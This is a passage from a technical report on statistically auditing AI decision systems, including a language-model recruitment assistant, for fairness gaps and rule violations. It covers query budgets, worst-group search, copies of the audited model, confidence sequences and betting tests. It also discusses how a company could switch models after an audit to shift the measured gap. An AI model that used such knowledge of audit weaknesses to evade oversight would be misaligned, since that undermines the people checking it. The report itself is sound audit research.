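1. Go through the past records for the group until τ approved people with that outcome have appeared, where τ is a number fixed in advance. Dividing τ by the number of records estimates the share of the group that the bank approved and that had the outcome.
2. Draw new applicants from the group and observe their outcomes, approving those the bank would have rejected, until τ people with that outcome have appeared. Dividing τ by the number of applicants estimates the share of the whole group with the outcome.
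3. Divide the first share by the second.

The auditor repeats this for both outcomes in every group and declares the bank unfair if any two groups' rates for the same outcome differ by more than ε/2. The first step requires no queries, so the auditor only needs to limit queries in the second.

A simpler baseline obtains outcomes for every rejected applicant, while RS-Audit ignores those outside the group it is estimating. For a group that makes up a tenth of applicants and has the same rejection rate as everyone else, this reduces the bound on the number of outcomes needed to a tenth of the baseline's. Das and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the data, no algorithm can need substantially fewer outcomes in the worst case. In simulations on two public datasets, one about income and one about law school admissions, their algorithms cost around 50% less than the baselines.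 Every outcome in these datasets was already known.

The guarantee is less practical than the algorithm. It only covers distinguishing a model with no difference from one with a difference above ε, and many real models probably lie in between. It also sets τ at 576 ln(8k/δ) / ε² for k groups. With two groups and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 1.3 million people for each outcome in each group. In one set of experiments, Das and colleagues capped τ at 1,000 to keep the running time down, so the proof doesn't cover all of those runs.

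The second algorithm, Exp-Audit, saves money by predicting most of the missing outcomes. It assumes that the features of people with each outcome in each group follow a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and that the distributions for the two outcomes are far enough apart to distinguish. The auditor learns the distributions' shapes from approved applicants, correcting for the absence of rejected ones, and overrides a limited number of rejections to estimate roughly how common each outcome is. The auditor can then predict the outcomes of many more people from their features alone, so the number of defaults it must pay for stops growing as ε shrinks.

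On artificial data that satisfied these assumptions, Exp-Audit was much cheaper than RS-Audit and its estimates varied less, but they were about 0.05 too low. That is the entire error allowed in most of the examples here, and an underestimate favours the bank. Real applicants may also fit the assumed distributions poorly, and the fit is hardest to check for rejected applicants because their outcomes are missing.

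### Many groups named in advance

If the auditor lists 50 groups before drawing any queries and then estimates the assistant's selection rate for each, at least one estimate is likely to be off by more than ε, as with the twenty configurations earlier. The chance is 92% if the estimates are independent.

The union bound gives a simple correction. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. If each of k estimates fails with probability at most δ/k, the chance of any failure is at most k × δ/k = δ. Replacing δ with δ/k in Hoeffding's budget gives

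n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²) queries per group.

For k = 50 groups and ε = δ = 0.05, each group needs 1,521 queries, compared with 738 for a single rate. With 500 groups, each would need 1,981. The number per group grows slowly because k appears inside the logarithm, but 50 groups with no members in common still need 76,050 queries in total.

The union bound doesn't require the estimates to be independent, so the groups can overlap. A woman over sixty can count towards the rates for women, for people over sixty and for women over sixty. If the auditor samples some combinations of sex and age more heavily than others, they have to weight the responses when pooling them.

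Comparing every group with every other takes more queries. Fifty groups form 1,225 pairs, and applying the union bound directly to the gaps between them gives ln(2 × 1,225 / 0.05) / 0.05², or 4,320 queries per group. Estimating each group's rate to within 2.5 points would take 6,081, so bounding the gaps directly still saves queries, though less than it did for two groups.

These bounds assume the auditor names the groups before seeing the results. If the auditor instead searches the results for the group with the worst rate, k must count every group the search could have returned.

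### What the official texts require

Neither New York City's bias-audit rule nor the US guidelines specify a minimum sample size. The guidelines allow an employer with many applicants to keep records for only a sample of them, provided the sample is "adequate in size". A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC may consider results from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

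The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an annual audit of automated hiring tools under Local Law 144. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the rate of the most selected category, using categories for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish the ratios, but the rule sets no minimum ratio.

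The rule's worked example shows how imprecise a ratio can be for a small category. Among 2,571 applicants in 14 combined categories, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 215 of 412 white men, the category with the highest selection rate. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.789, just below four-fifths, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 1.40. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

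In the same example, the tool selects 95 of 226 Black men, giving a ratio of 0.806. This is above four-fifths, but the evidence of a real difference is far stronger than for the previous group. If Black and white men had the same chance of selection, a gap this large would arise only about 1.4% of the time. This result would not pass a union bound over all 13 comparisons with white men. Still, an auditor who checked only whether each ratio was below 0.8 would flag the group with weaker evidence of a difference and overlook Black men.

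The city lets an auditor exclude any category with less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculations, if they justify this and publish the category's size and selection rate. The auditor could therefore exclude the 17 women. But the precision of an estimate depends on the number of people in the category, not their share of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a category of 1,900, which is large enough for a good estimate. In the city's second example, with 168 applicants, a category of 4 people is above 2%, so the auditor has to include it.

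In the second example, a tool scores candidates, and the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. Two categories, one of 16 people and one of 4, have the highest share, 75%, and the auditor divides every other category's share by it. The highest of 14 noisy rates tends to be high partly by chance, which lowers the other categories' ratios.

An auditor with query access could avoid small categories by sending equal numbers of applications from each, but a New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection rule restricts this. Audits may use test data only if there is too little historical data from real applicants for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule doesn't define. One of its examples is an employment agency whose six months of data are insufficient, but the example doesn't include the number of applicants. The preference for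 historical data is reasonable because invented applications may not resemble real ones, but it prevents the auditor from choosing the size of each category.

The federal guidelines may soon lose much of their force. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the guidelines, is unconstitutional. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for unequal outcomes it did not intend. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts from January 2027. A lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, pointed out that the opinion does not change the statute or the regulations, and that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims. New York City defines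 its ratio in its own rule, so a federal rescission would not remove the city's audit requirement.

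## When the auditor fits a model or searches for the worst group

Suppose the recruitment assistant breaks its rule on exactly 10% of applications in each of 100 groups, and the auditor sends 100 queries for each group. The group with the most violations will typically show a rate of about 18%, for the same reason that the best of the twenty identical configurations looked better than it was. If the auditor sends another 100 queries for that group, the rate in the new queries will probably be close to 10%.

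Fitting a model has the same effect in the other direction. The copy that best matches the assistant's decisions on the sample will usually match them less well on new applications, because the auditor chose it for its fit to that sample. In both cases the auditor needs a guarantee that covers every candidate the search could have returned.

### One sample for every candidate

Take the copies first. Let F be the set of possible copies and |F| their number. A copy's loss is 1 on every application that it decides differently from the assistant, and 0 otherwise. For one fixed copy, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of ε or more to 2 exp(−2nε²). By the union bound,

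P(at least one copy's risk is off by ε or more) ≤ 2|F| exp(−2nε²),

and setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

n = ln(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²).

With this many queries, all the empirical risks are within ε of the true risks at once with probability 1 − δ, which is called uniform convergence. The formula is the same as for a list of groups, but each group needed its own n queries, whereas the auditor can run every copy on the same n applications. For ε = δ = 0.05, the auditor needs 738 queries for one candidate, 2,120 for a thousand and 3,501 for a million.

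Uniform convergence also shows how good the chosen copy is. Let f̂ be the candidate with the lowest empirical risk, and f* the one with the lowest true risk. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because no candidate has a lower empirical risk than f̂. So ERM finds a candidate whose risk is within 2ε of the lowest. To come within 0.05 of the best of 1,000 candidates, the auditor needs ε = 0.025, which takes 8,478 queries. If the best candidate is wrong on 20% of applications, the chosen one may be wrong on as many as 25%.

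### Infinitely many candidates

The formula can't be used when F is infinite, as with the rules "forward everyone older than t", where t can be any number. But many values of t lead to identical decisions on a given sample. If 750 applicants all have different ages, these rules can split them in only 751 of the 2⁷⁵⁰ conceivable ways.

The VC dimension measures this limit. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter, meaning label in every possible way. The age rules have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept the older of two applicants without the younger but never the reverse. Straight-line rules on two features have a VC dimension of 3. When 2n is at least d, a class with VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most (2en/d)^d ways, which grows far more slowly than 2²ⁿ.

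The proof of uniform convergence imagines a second sample of n queries. If a candidate's empirical risk is far from its true risk, it will probably also be far from its empirical risk on the second sample. Only the candidates' behaviour on the 2n points then matters, so the number of labellings takes the place of |F|. The classic bound by Vapnik and Chervonenkis is

P(some candidate is off by more than ε) ≤ 4 (2en/d)^d exp(−nε²/8).

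For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, this requires about 408,000 queries. Sharper results show that the number needed is of order (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², as Ajarra and Basu note in their paper on model updates. For the same values that expression is about 5,200, but it leaves out a constant factor, so an auditor can't use it to decide how many queries to make. If the class can shatter sets of any size, as with the memorising function in the first section, no number of queries gives uniform convergence for every population.

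### Searching for the worst-treated group

A model can look fair for every group on a short list and still treat some combination of them badly. Suppose the assistant forwards all men under 40, all women over 40, and nobody else. If the four combinations of sex and age are equally common, it forwards half of each sex and half of each age group, but rejects every woman under 40. Kearns and colleagues (2018) called this problem fairness gerrymandering.

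An auditor can look for such cases by searching over combinations of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a group definition can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore each attribute, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups. For this many groups and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,936 as the number of sampled applications that must fall in a group before its observed violation rate is reliable, even if the group is the worst of all 59,049.

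Searching so many groups therefore takes only about four times as many queries per group as examining one. The rarity of a group matters much more. For a group that makes up a tenth of the log, the auditor needs about 29,000 random queries to get 2,936 members. If all ten attributes split the applicants evenly and independently, the auditor needs about three million for a group defined by all ten. An auditor with a smaller sample can still search safely by ignoring every group with fewer than 2,936 members in the sample.

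As attributes are added, computing time grows much faster than the required sample. A computer can check 59,049 groups in seconds. Thirty attributes give about 200 trillion groups. The formula then requires 7,330 members per group, only two and a half times as many as for 59,049 groups, but checking the groups one at a time is no longer practical.

The auditor can search more cleverly by fitting a model. They label each response 1 if it broke the rule and 0 if it didn't, then look for a group definition that predicts the violations. According to Ajarra and Basu, Kearns and colleagues reduced the check for an excessive gap to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing, without assuming that any rule in the class is exactly right. Ajarra and Basu add that Hsu and colleagues (2024) proved this learning problem computationally hard even for features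 with bell-shaped distributions and groups defined by a single straight cut.

Auditors therefore often have to use a search method that may miss the worst group. If the method finds a group with a high violation rate, they can still rely on that estimate, because the uniform convergence guarantee covers every group in the class. They can't be as confident that no such group exists when the method finds nothing.

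### Testing the result on fresh queries

If the auditor only needs to know how badly the assistant treats the group they found, they can use fewer queries by searching on one sample and then drawing a new one from that group alone. The group is fixed before the new queries, so the ordinary bound applies and 738 new queries are enough. If the auditor wants to test the five worst-looking groups, the union bound raises this to 1,060 queries per group.

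The first sample can be any size, and the auditor can search it however they like, including by eye. A poor search will lead to a less interesting group, but the estimate for that group will still be valid. But the auditor can use the second sample only once. If they see the result and then narrow the group to "women under 40 with a career gap", they have started another search and need a third sample.

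A fresh test can show that the assistant breaks the rule on 25% of a group's applications, but not that every other group does better. The auditor needs uniform convergence and a search that checks every group to support that second claim.

### Choosing a replacement model

In the search for a replacement model mentioned earlier, Ajarra and Basu give the auditor a class of models the company has declared and a random sample of applications with the old model's decisions. The auditor picks the model whose demographic parity gap on the sample is closest to the old model's. This is ERM, except that the auditor minimises the difference between two gaps instead of a rate of wrong decisions. Ajarra and Basu call a class "weakly auditable" if the auditor can find one suitable model to any chosen accuracy, and "strongly auditable" if the auditor can find all of them.

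For a finite class, they prove that a sample of order

(18/ε²) ln(8|F|/δ)

is enough. The proof splits the allowed error into three equal parts, one for the chosen model's sampling error, one for an imperfect search and one for the sampling error of the best model. With 1,000 possible replacements and ε = δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 86,000 applications from each of the two groups. This is more than necessary. If the auditor follows the same steps but uses the version of Hoeffding's inequality for a gap, about 40,600 per group are enough.

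The auditor has to send only a small share of these applications to the old model. A replacement's gap depends only on its own decisions and the applicants' groups, so an auditor who can run the replacements can measure their gaps on any large collection of applications. Measuring the old model's gap to an accuracy of 0.05 takes 1,476 queries per group. The ln|F| term then increases only the number of applications and the computing time needed, which are often easier to get than queries to the old model.

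For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu replace the VC dimension with an "SP dimension", named after statistical parity, another term for demographic parity. It reflects that different labellings can produce the same gap. In their example, the sample has one person from the first group and two from the second. These three people can be labelled in eight ways, but the gap can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and their formula counts five distinct labellings. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of this count, about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3.

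They conclude that auditing requires less information than learning, but the difference seems small. For two people from each group, their formula counts 12 of the 16 labellings as distinct, although only five gaps are possible. Their sample-size bounds also have nearly the same form as those for learning.

Some of the results for infinite classes depend on a claim that is false in general. In the proof of their Lemma 3, Ajarra and Basu argue that a largest shattered set can never lie entirely within one group. If it did, they say, one could add a person from the other group and extend each classifier either to accept or to reject that person, so the class would shatter a larger set, a contradiction. But this assumes that the class contains both extended classifiers, and it may not.

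An example that Yan and Zhang use for another purpose shows the problem. One group contains a single person, whom every classifier in the class rejects. The other contains n people, whom the classifiers can label in every possible way. The largest shattered set is the whole second group, because no classifier accepts the person in the first.

Ajarra and Basu use the lemma to prove both their lower bound on the sample size and their claim that no class with infinite VC dimension is auditable, so neither proof holds for all classes. The lower bound has a second problem. The theorem states that the sample must grow as 1/ε², but the proof ends with 1/ε. Their bound for finite classes doesn't use the lemma.

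In Ajarra and Basu's experiments, the company replaced its old model, a logistic regression, with either a small neural network or a random forest. The two datasets covered reoffending (COMPAS) and school results. Both replacement classes are infinite, so they drew a fixed number of models from each and tried to identify those with the same gap as the old model. In one experiment, 7.5% of the models had that gap, and the auditor identified them accurately from 200 samples.

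The text reports errors in estimating the gap itself as consistently below 0.005, but the results table for 1,000 samples gives 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the school data. The near-perfect identification of suitable models on the school data may also be weak evidence of how well sampling works. The version of that dataset in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* has only 395 students, so 1,000 samples could cover nearly all of them.

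### Fitting a copy of the current model

Model reconstruction estimates the gap of the model in use by measuring the gap of a copy. Yan and Zhang show that if the copy disagrees with the model on a share α of the population, and the smaller group makes up a share π, the two gaps differ by at most α/π. If the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants, guaranteeing that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true gap requires a copy that agrees with the model on at least 99.5% of applications.

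Whether this is practical depends on what the auditor knows about the model. Suppose they have 1,000 candidates and know that one of them is an exact copy. They can then discard any candidate that makes a single mistake. A candidate that is wrong on more than 0.5% of applications survives n random queries with a probability below 0.995ⁿ, so

n = ln(1,000/0.05) / 0.005 = 1,981 queries

are enough to eliminate all such candidates. Without a copy, estimating the gap from random draws took 8,198 queries for a group of this size.

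If no candidate matches the model exactly, the auditor must rely on the 2ε guarantee for ERM. The auditor then needs about 850,000 queries to come within half a percentage point of the best candidate, which may itself be too inaccurate. Needing fewer queries depends on knowing that the class contains the model, which an auditor can rarely confirm for a commercial system.

Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor does know this, and also knows the population of inputs. Their auditor chooses queries instead of drawing them at random. After each answer, it keeps only the classifiers that agree with all the answers so far, a set called the version space. The auditor can stop when the largest and smallest gaps in this set are at most 2ε apart, and report the midpoint.

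For example, suppose an auditor knows that a model forwards everyone who scores at least t on a test marked from 0 to 1,000, but doesn't know t. Querying the model on a score of 500 eliminates about half the possible values of t. Each further query can halve what remains, so ten queries identify t exactly. The auditor can then compute the gap from the two groups' test scores without querying the model again.

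For more complicated classes, it is harder to choose the next query. The best deterministic strategy picks the one that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, but Yan and Zhang prove that even estimating this number roughly is computationally intractable. They therefore propose a practical algorithm:

1. A learning program proposes a classifier as a guess at the company's model.
2. The auditor looks for two classifiers that agree with the guess on a set of planned queries, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest.
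3. If these gaps are more than 2ε apart, the auditor adds queries on which at least one of the two classifiers disagrees with the guess, and repeats step 2.
4. Otherwise the auditor sends the planned queries to the company's model. If every answer matches the guess, the auditor reports the midpoint of the two gaps. If not, the learning program corrects its guess and the process starts again.

Step 2 uses constrained ERM, which minimises the error on one set of examples while allowing no errors on another. To find the largest gap in favour of men, the auditor sets the right answer to "forward" for men and "reject" for women, and requires a match with the guess on every planned query. The number of restarts is limited because, with 1,000 classifiers, a learning program that always takes the majority vote of those remaining makes at most about ten mistakes.

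### Protection against later changes

The range of gaps in the version space also limits how much the gap can change if the company later switches to another classifier in the class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. The new classifier was already in the version space, so the reported gap is still within ε of the truth. Yan and Zhang call an audit with this property manipulation-proof.

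Random sampling doesn't offer this protection. In one of their examples, with ε = 0.05, the class can label the 800 people in one group in any way, and every classifier in the class rejects everyone in the other group. The auditor queries 400 of the 800 at random and gets a good estimate of the current gap. But nothing limits the model's decisions on the other 400, so the company can later change the gap by as much as 0.5.

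This protection can require many more queries. In the counterexample to Lemma 3, the auditor can measure the current gap to within 0.25 with a few random queries. To ensure that the gap stays that close after any consistent change, the auditor must query more than half of the second group, however large it is.

Yan and Zhang obtain their most precise result for linear models, which give each feature a weight and accept an applicant if the total is above a threshold. They assume that each group's features follow a bell-shaped distribution with a known average and spread. The auditor starts from the group's average applicant, changes one feature at a time, and uses binary search to find the distance at which the decision flips. If the distances for d standardised features are m₁ to m_d, the average applicant's distance from the decision boundary is

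r = 1 / √(1/m₁² + … + 1/m_d²).

The normal distribution then gives the share of the group on each side of the boundary. The number of queries is roughly proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors. If d is large, the auditor can use random sampling instead, so the number of queries needed is of order min(d, 1/ε²). Yan and Zhang prove that no algorithm can use substantially fewer in the worst case.

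The logarithmic factors matter in practice. With the algorithm's constants, an accuracy of 0.05 takes about 480 queries for ten features, compared with 2,952 for random sampling. For 100 features, the algorithm takes about 6,600 queries, so random sampling is better. The algorithm's queries may also be unrealistic. With ten features, some queries set one feature about 10,600 standard deviations from the average, and an audit API might reject them as errors.

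Yan and Zhang tested the general algorithm on logistic regressions for the COMPAS and school data, with between 20 and 120 queries. It left a smaller range of possible gaps than random sampling at every query budget. One of the two active methods usually had a smaller average error than random sampling, but neither active method was always better than the other. They measured this error by averaging over 500 classifiers from the version space, so the experiment doesn't show whether the methods beat the usual estimate, which is the difference between two observed rates.

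### Models that can fit anything

Choosing queries carefully helps only if one answer tells the auditor something about others. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* considers the extreme case, a class that can label a finite population in every possible way. After the audit, the company could accept all the men the auditor didn't query and reject all the women, or do the reverse. The range of gaps it could produce is exactly

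2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried).

Suppose the population has 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the auditor queries 375 of each. The range is 1.925, only slightly less than the 2 before the audit. The formula depends only on how many people the auditor queried from each group, so no method of choosing them can do better than random sampling. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know the model's class, since they can't rule out any labelling.

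Less flexible models can behave almost the same way. The paper simulates a model that remembers chosen answers for some people and rejects everyone else. With 1,000 people and 100 queries, careful selection stopped helping once the model could remember about 700 answers. The paper also considers models that can fit any audit set and still be accurate on the rest of the population. For these models, it proves only a lower bound on the range of gaps, which doesn't by itself show that random queries are as good as carefully chosen ones.

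In experiments on three datasets, the auditor queried a random tenth of the people and then measured how far the gap could still move. The researchers tried 500 settings of linear models, simple neural networks and tree-based models, and measured each one's flexibility by how well it could fit random labels. More flexible models generally left a wider range of possible gaps. The range reached almost 2 on two of the datasets, while linear models left a very narrow range on the larger datasets. On the small school dataset, even linear models were flexible enough to be hard to audit.

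These results concern later changes to the model. An auditor can still measure the current gap to within 0.05 with 1,476 random queries per group, however flexible the model is. The recruitment assistant uses a language model, which is probably far too flexible for a useful manipulation-proof guarantee, so an auditor worried about later changes would do better to repeat the audit with new random queries.

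### Audits of language models with small copies

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the version space to language models. Its method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), audits models that return scores and measures whether they rank people or texts equally well in two groups. For each group, the auditor calculates the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The gap is the difference between the two AUCs, and calculating it requires correct labels as well as group membership.

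BAFA trains two copies of BERT, a much smaller language model, to imitate the audited model. Both copies must match the scores observed so far to within a set tolerance. Within that limit, the auditor trains one to maximize the AUC gap and the other to minimize it. The auditor next queries the audited model on the texts where the two copies disagree most. As the answers come in, the two gaps move closer together, and the auditor reports their midpoint.

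Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target. The middle method fits the same kind of copies but doesn't choose its queries actively. Stratified sampling draws random queries from each group without fitting a copy.

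| Audited model | Target error | BAFA | Copies without active queries | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries was a factor of 41. Most of it came from fitting the copies, which reduced queries by a factor of 13, and active selection reduced them by a further factor of three. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The hate-speech classifier was also a relative of BERT, so it was unusually easy to copy. For GPT-4.1-mini, the reduction was a factor of five at the stricter target, and BAFA did worse than random sampling for the first 100 or so queries.

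The last row provides very little evidence because the true gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were between about 0.02 and 0.045. An auditor who always reported a gap of zero would have met the 0.05 target without any queries.

The numbers in the table aren't comparable with the budgets for ε and δ in this report because they are average errors over many runs, and an average may be below the target even if several runs are well above it. A real auditor also can't observe the error, so can't tell when it reaches the target. They can observe the interval between the two copies' gaps, which contained the true gap more than 95% of the time on the hate-speech data but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating this interval as a guarantee when the copies and the audited model have different architectures. Repeatedly retraining BAFA's copies also takes a lot of computing time.

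The Active Fourier Auditor, which Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu proposed in 2024, uses a different kind of structure. It works with a model's Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly the decisions depend on each combination of attributes. Hartmann and colleagues note that it applies to discretised inputs, so an auditor would first have to turn a résumé into a list of categories. If two groups are equally common, and the auditor codes both the decision and the group as +1 or −1, the demographic parity gap is simply the average of

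decision × group.

This is the Fourier coefficient for the group attribute. Estimating it to within 0.05 still takes 2,952 random queries, so rewriting the gap this way doesn't by itself reduce the number needed. Reducing it would require further structure, such as a model whose decisions depend on only a few combinations of attributes.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced earlier as a way to correct a judge with human labels, lets an auditor use a copy without having to trust it. The auditor fits the copy on one set of queries and computes its gap on a very large collection of applications. They then send fresh random queries to the real model to estimate how far the copy's gap is from the model's.

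The more often the copy agrees with the model, the fewer fresh queries this correction needs. Suppose the assistant forwards about half of each group and the auditor wants a 95% margin of two percentage points on the gap. By the normal approximation, plain sampling needs about 4,800 queries per group. If the copy agrees with the assistant on 95% of applications, the auditor needs about 960 fresh queries per group, plus those used to fit the copy. If the copy is poor, the margin will be wider, but the estimate will still be centred on the assistant's true gap.

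## Stopping early and using richer outputs

The query budgets so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance and checks the results once. An auditor with 750 queries will more likely send them in batches and check the results after each batch. If 70 of the first 200 responses break a rule that may be broken in at most 10% of responses, the other 550 queries seem unnecessary. The auditor can stop there and keep the guarantee, but only with a confidence interval designed for repeated checks.

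An auditor can also save queries by learning more from each one, for example by asking the company for the model's scores or internal activations. This can reduce the number of queries a lot, but sometimes the auditor measures something other than compliance with the rule.

### How repeated looks raise the error rate

Suppose the auditor sends the 750 queries in ten batches of 75 and computes a 95% normal-approximation interval from all the data so far after each batch. If the true rate is near 50%, each interval has about a 5% chance of missing it, but the chance that at least one of the ten misses it is about 19%. That chance would be 40% if the intervals were independent, but it is lower because they share data. An auditor who stops as soon as an interval lies wholly on one side of the limit is especially likely to stop at an interval that misses the true rate.

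The chance of a false positive grows with the number of looks at the data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies with no real effect and 100 looks at the data. Stopping at the first result below the usual 5% threshold gave a false positive in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a method designed for repeated looks. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the chance of a false positive under the 5% stopping rule tends to 100% if the sample can grow without limit.

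Hoeffding's interval is wide enough to hide much of the effect of repeated looks. When the true rate is near 50%, the interval misses it only about 0.7% of the time, so ten looks can't raise the chance of a miss above 7%. The exact methods recommended earlier for losses of 0 or 1 are much less conservative.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that repeated looks at interim results are hard to detect from the data alone, so the auditor should publish the stopping rule along with the result.

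### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each query, that all contain the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only at a single sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the auditor can stop after any query, for any reason, and the chance that the final interval misses the true rate is still at most δ. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) developed many of the modern versions in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*.

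The simplest construction applies the union bound to looks instead of groups. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, allots the look after query n a failure probability of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these add up to exactly δ. Putting δₙ into Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

R̂ₙ ± √(ln(π²n² / (3δ)) / (2n)).

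A tighter version uses a weighted average of the losses. The auditor fixes the weight λᵢ before query i. With the formula in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025), the margin for losses between 0 and 1 is

(ln(2/δ) + Σλᵢ²/8) / Σλᵢ.

The table compares the options for δ = 0.05. The weights in the third row are √(8 ln(2/δ) / (i ln(i + 1))), capped at 1.

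| When the auditor may look | Margin after 750 queries (points) | Queries for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 5.0 | 738 |
| At ten planned points, with δ/10 for each | 6.3 | 1,199 |
| After every query, weighted average | 6.8 | about 1,700 |
| After every query, plain average | 10.8 | 4,172 |

Checking the results repeatedly during an audit requires wider margins of error, so it is worthwhile only if there is a good chance of stopping early. An auditor who intends to run all the planned queries should check the results only once, at the end.

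### Testing by betting

For a loss of 0 or 1, the auditor can get much narrower intervals from a betting game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) explain in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that if someone can make a lot of money by betting against a proposed rate, that rate is probably wrong.

Suppose the limit on the recruitment assistant's violation rate is 10%. The auditor starts with £1 of imaginary money and bets that the rate is lower. Each response without a violation multiplies the money by 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022, and each violation multiplies it by 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

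0.9 × (0.92/0.90) + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the rate is above 10%, the auditor loses money on average.

The auditor passes the assistant if the money ever reaches £20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this is at most 1/20 when the game is fair or unfavourable. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with £1 and stopped at £20 would come out ahead on average, which is impossible in such a game. The bound covers the whole game, so the auditor can check the money after every response.

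If the auditor finds two violations early on and none afterwards, the money reaches £20 at query 159 and the audit ends. A fixed plan would need about 2,200 queries to give an assistant with an 8% violation rate a 95% chance of passing. The next table shows how the bet performs when capped at 2,200 queries.

| True violation rate | Average queries with the bet | Passes with the bet | Passes with a fixed 2,200 |
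|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 155 | nearly always | nearly always |
| 5% | about 310 | nearly always | nearly always |
| 8% | about 1,130 | about 87% | about 95% |
| 9% | about 1,800 | about 35% | about 47% |

Betting saves over 90% of the queries when the assistant's rate is far below the limit. At a rate of 9%, wins and losses almost cancel, and about two-thirds of audits use all 2,200 queries without reaching a verdict. The auditor then saves less than a fifth of the queries on average and passes fewer compliant assistants.

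The multipliers 0.92/0.90 and 0.8 suit a true rate of 8%. A bolder bet would finish sooner if the true rate were 1% but lose money if it were 8%. Practical methods therefore adjust the stakes as results come in, which is valid provided the auditor sets each stake before seeing the response it applies to. To get a confidence sequence, the auditor plays one such game against every possible rate and keeps the rates for which the money has never reached £20. In Asiaee's experiments, confidence sequences built from betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to certify a claim than Hoeffding-type ones.

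Asiaee also lets the auditor concentrate on suspected failures as the test proceeds. The auditor could draw half the queries from the population and half from wherever violations now seem likely, then weight the losses as in importance sampling. No weight can exceed 2, because at least half the draws come from the population. But the Hoeffding-type margin doubles, so this approach helps more with finding violations than with measuring their rate, unless the auditor uses a betting sequence.

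### Betting on a fairness gap

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the method to differences between groups. The auditor sends one application from each group at a time and multiplies the money by

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁),

where Y₀ and Y₁ are the two decisions, 1 for forward and 0 for reject. With λ = 0.2, the money grows by a fifth if the assistant forwards the man and rejects the woman, shrinks by a fifth in the reverse case, and stays the same if it treats both alike. An algorithm sets λ from the earlier results. If the money reaches £20, the auditor declares the assistant unfair.

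A regulator will usually tolerate a small gap ε. The auditor then plays two games, one against each direction of unfairness, subtracts ε from the difference in each, and stops if either reaches £40. If the true gap is Δ, the expected number of queries is at most of order

ln(1 / (δ(Δ − ε)²)) / (Δ − ε)².

Apart from the logarithm, this is the same dependence on the distance from the limit as in a fixed-size audit.

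In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared a betting test with a standard test repeated after each batch. Without a correction, the repeated test produced far too many false alarms. Halving the allowed false-alarm rate at each batch fixed this when the model stayed the same, but usually made the test slower than betting. They also switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test still controlled false alarms, because its guarantee covers any period in which the gap is zero, even if the model or the applicants change. It is therefore suitable for monitoring a model in use.

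The test can only find unfairness. If the money stays low, the gap may be small or the auditor may have been unlucky, so a regulator can't treat the result as a pass. To certify a small gap, the auditor has to bet in the other direction, as in the bet against the 10% limit.

### Audits with decisions, scores or logits

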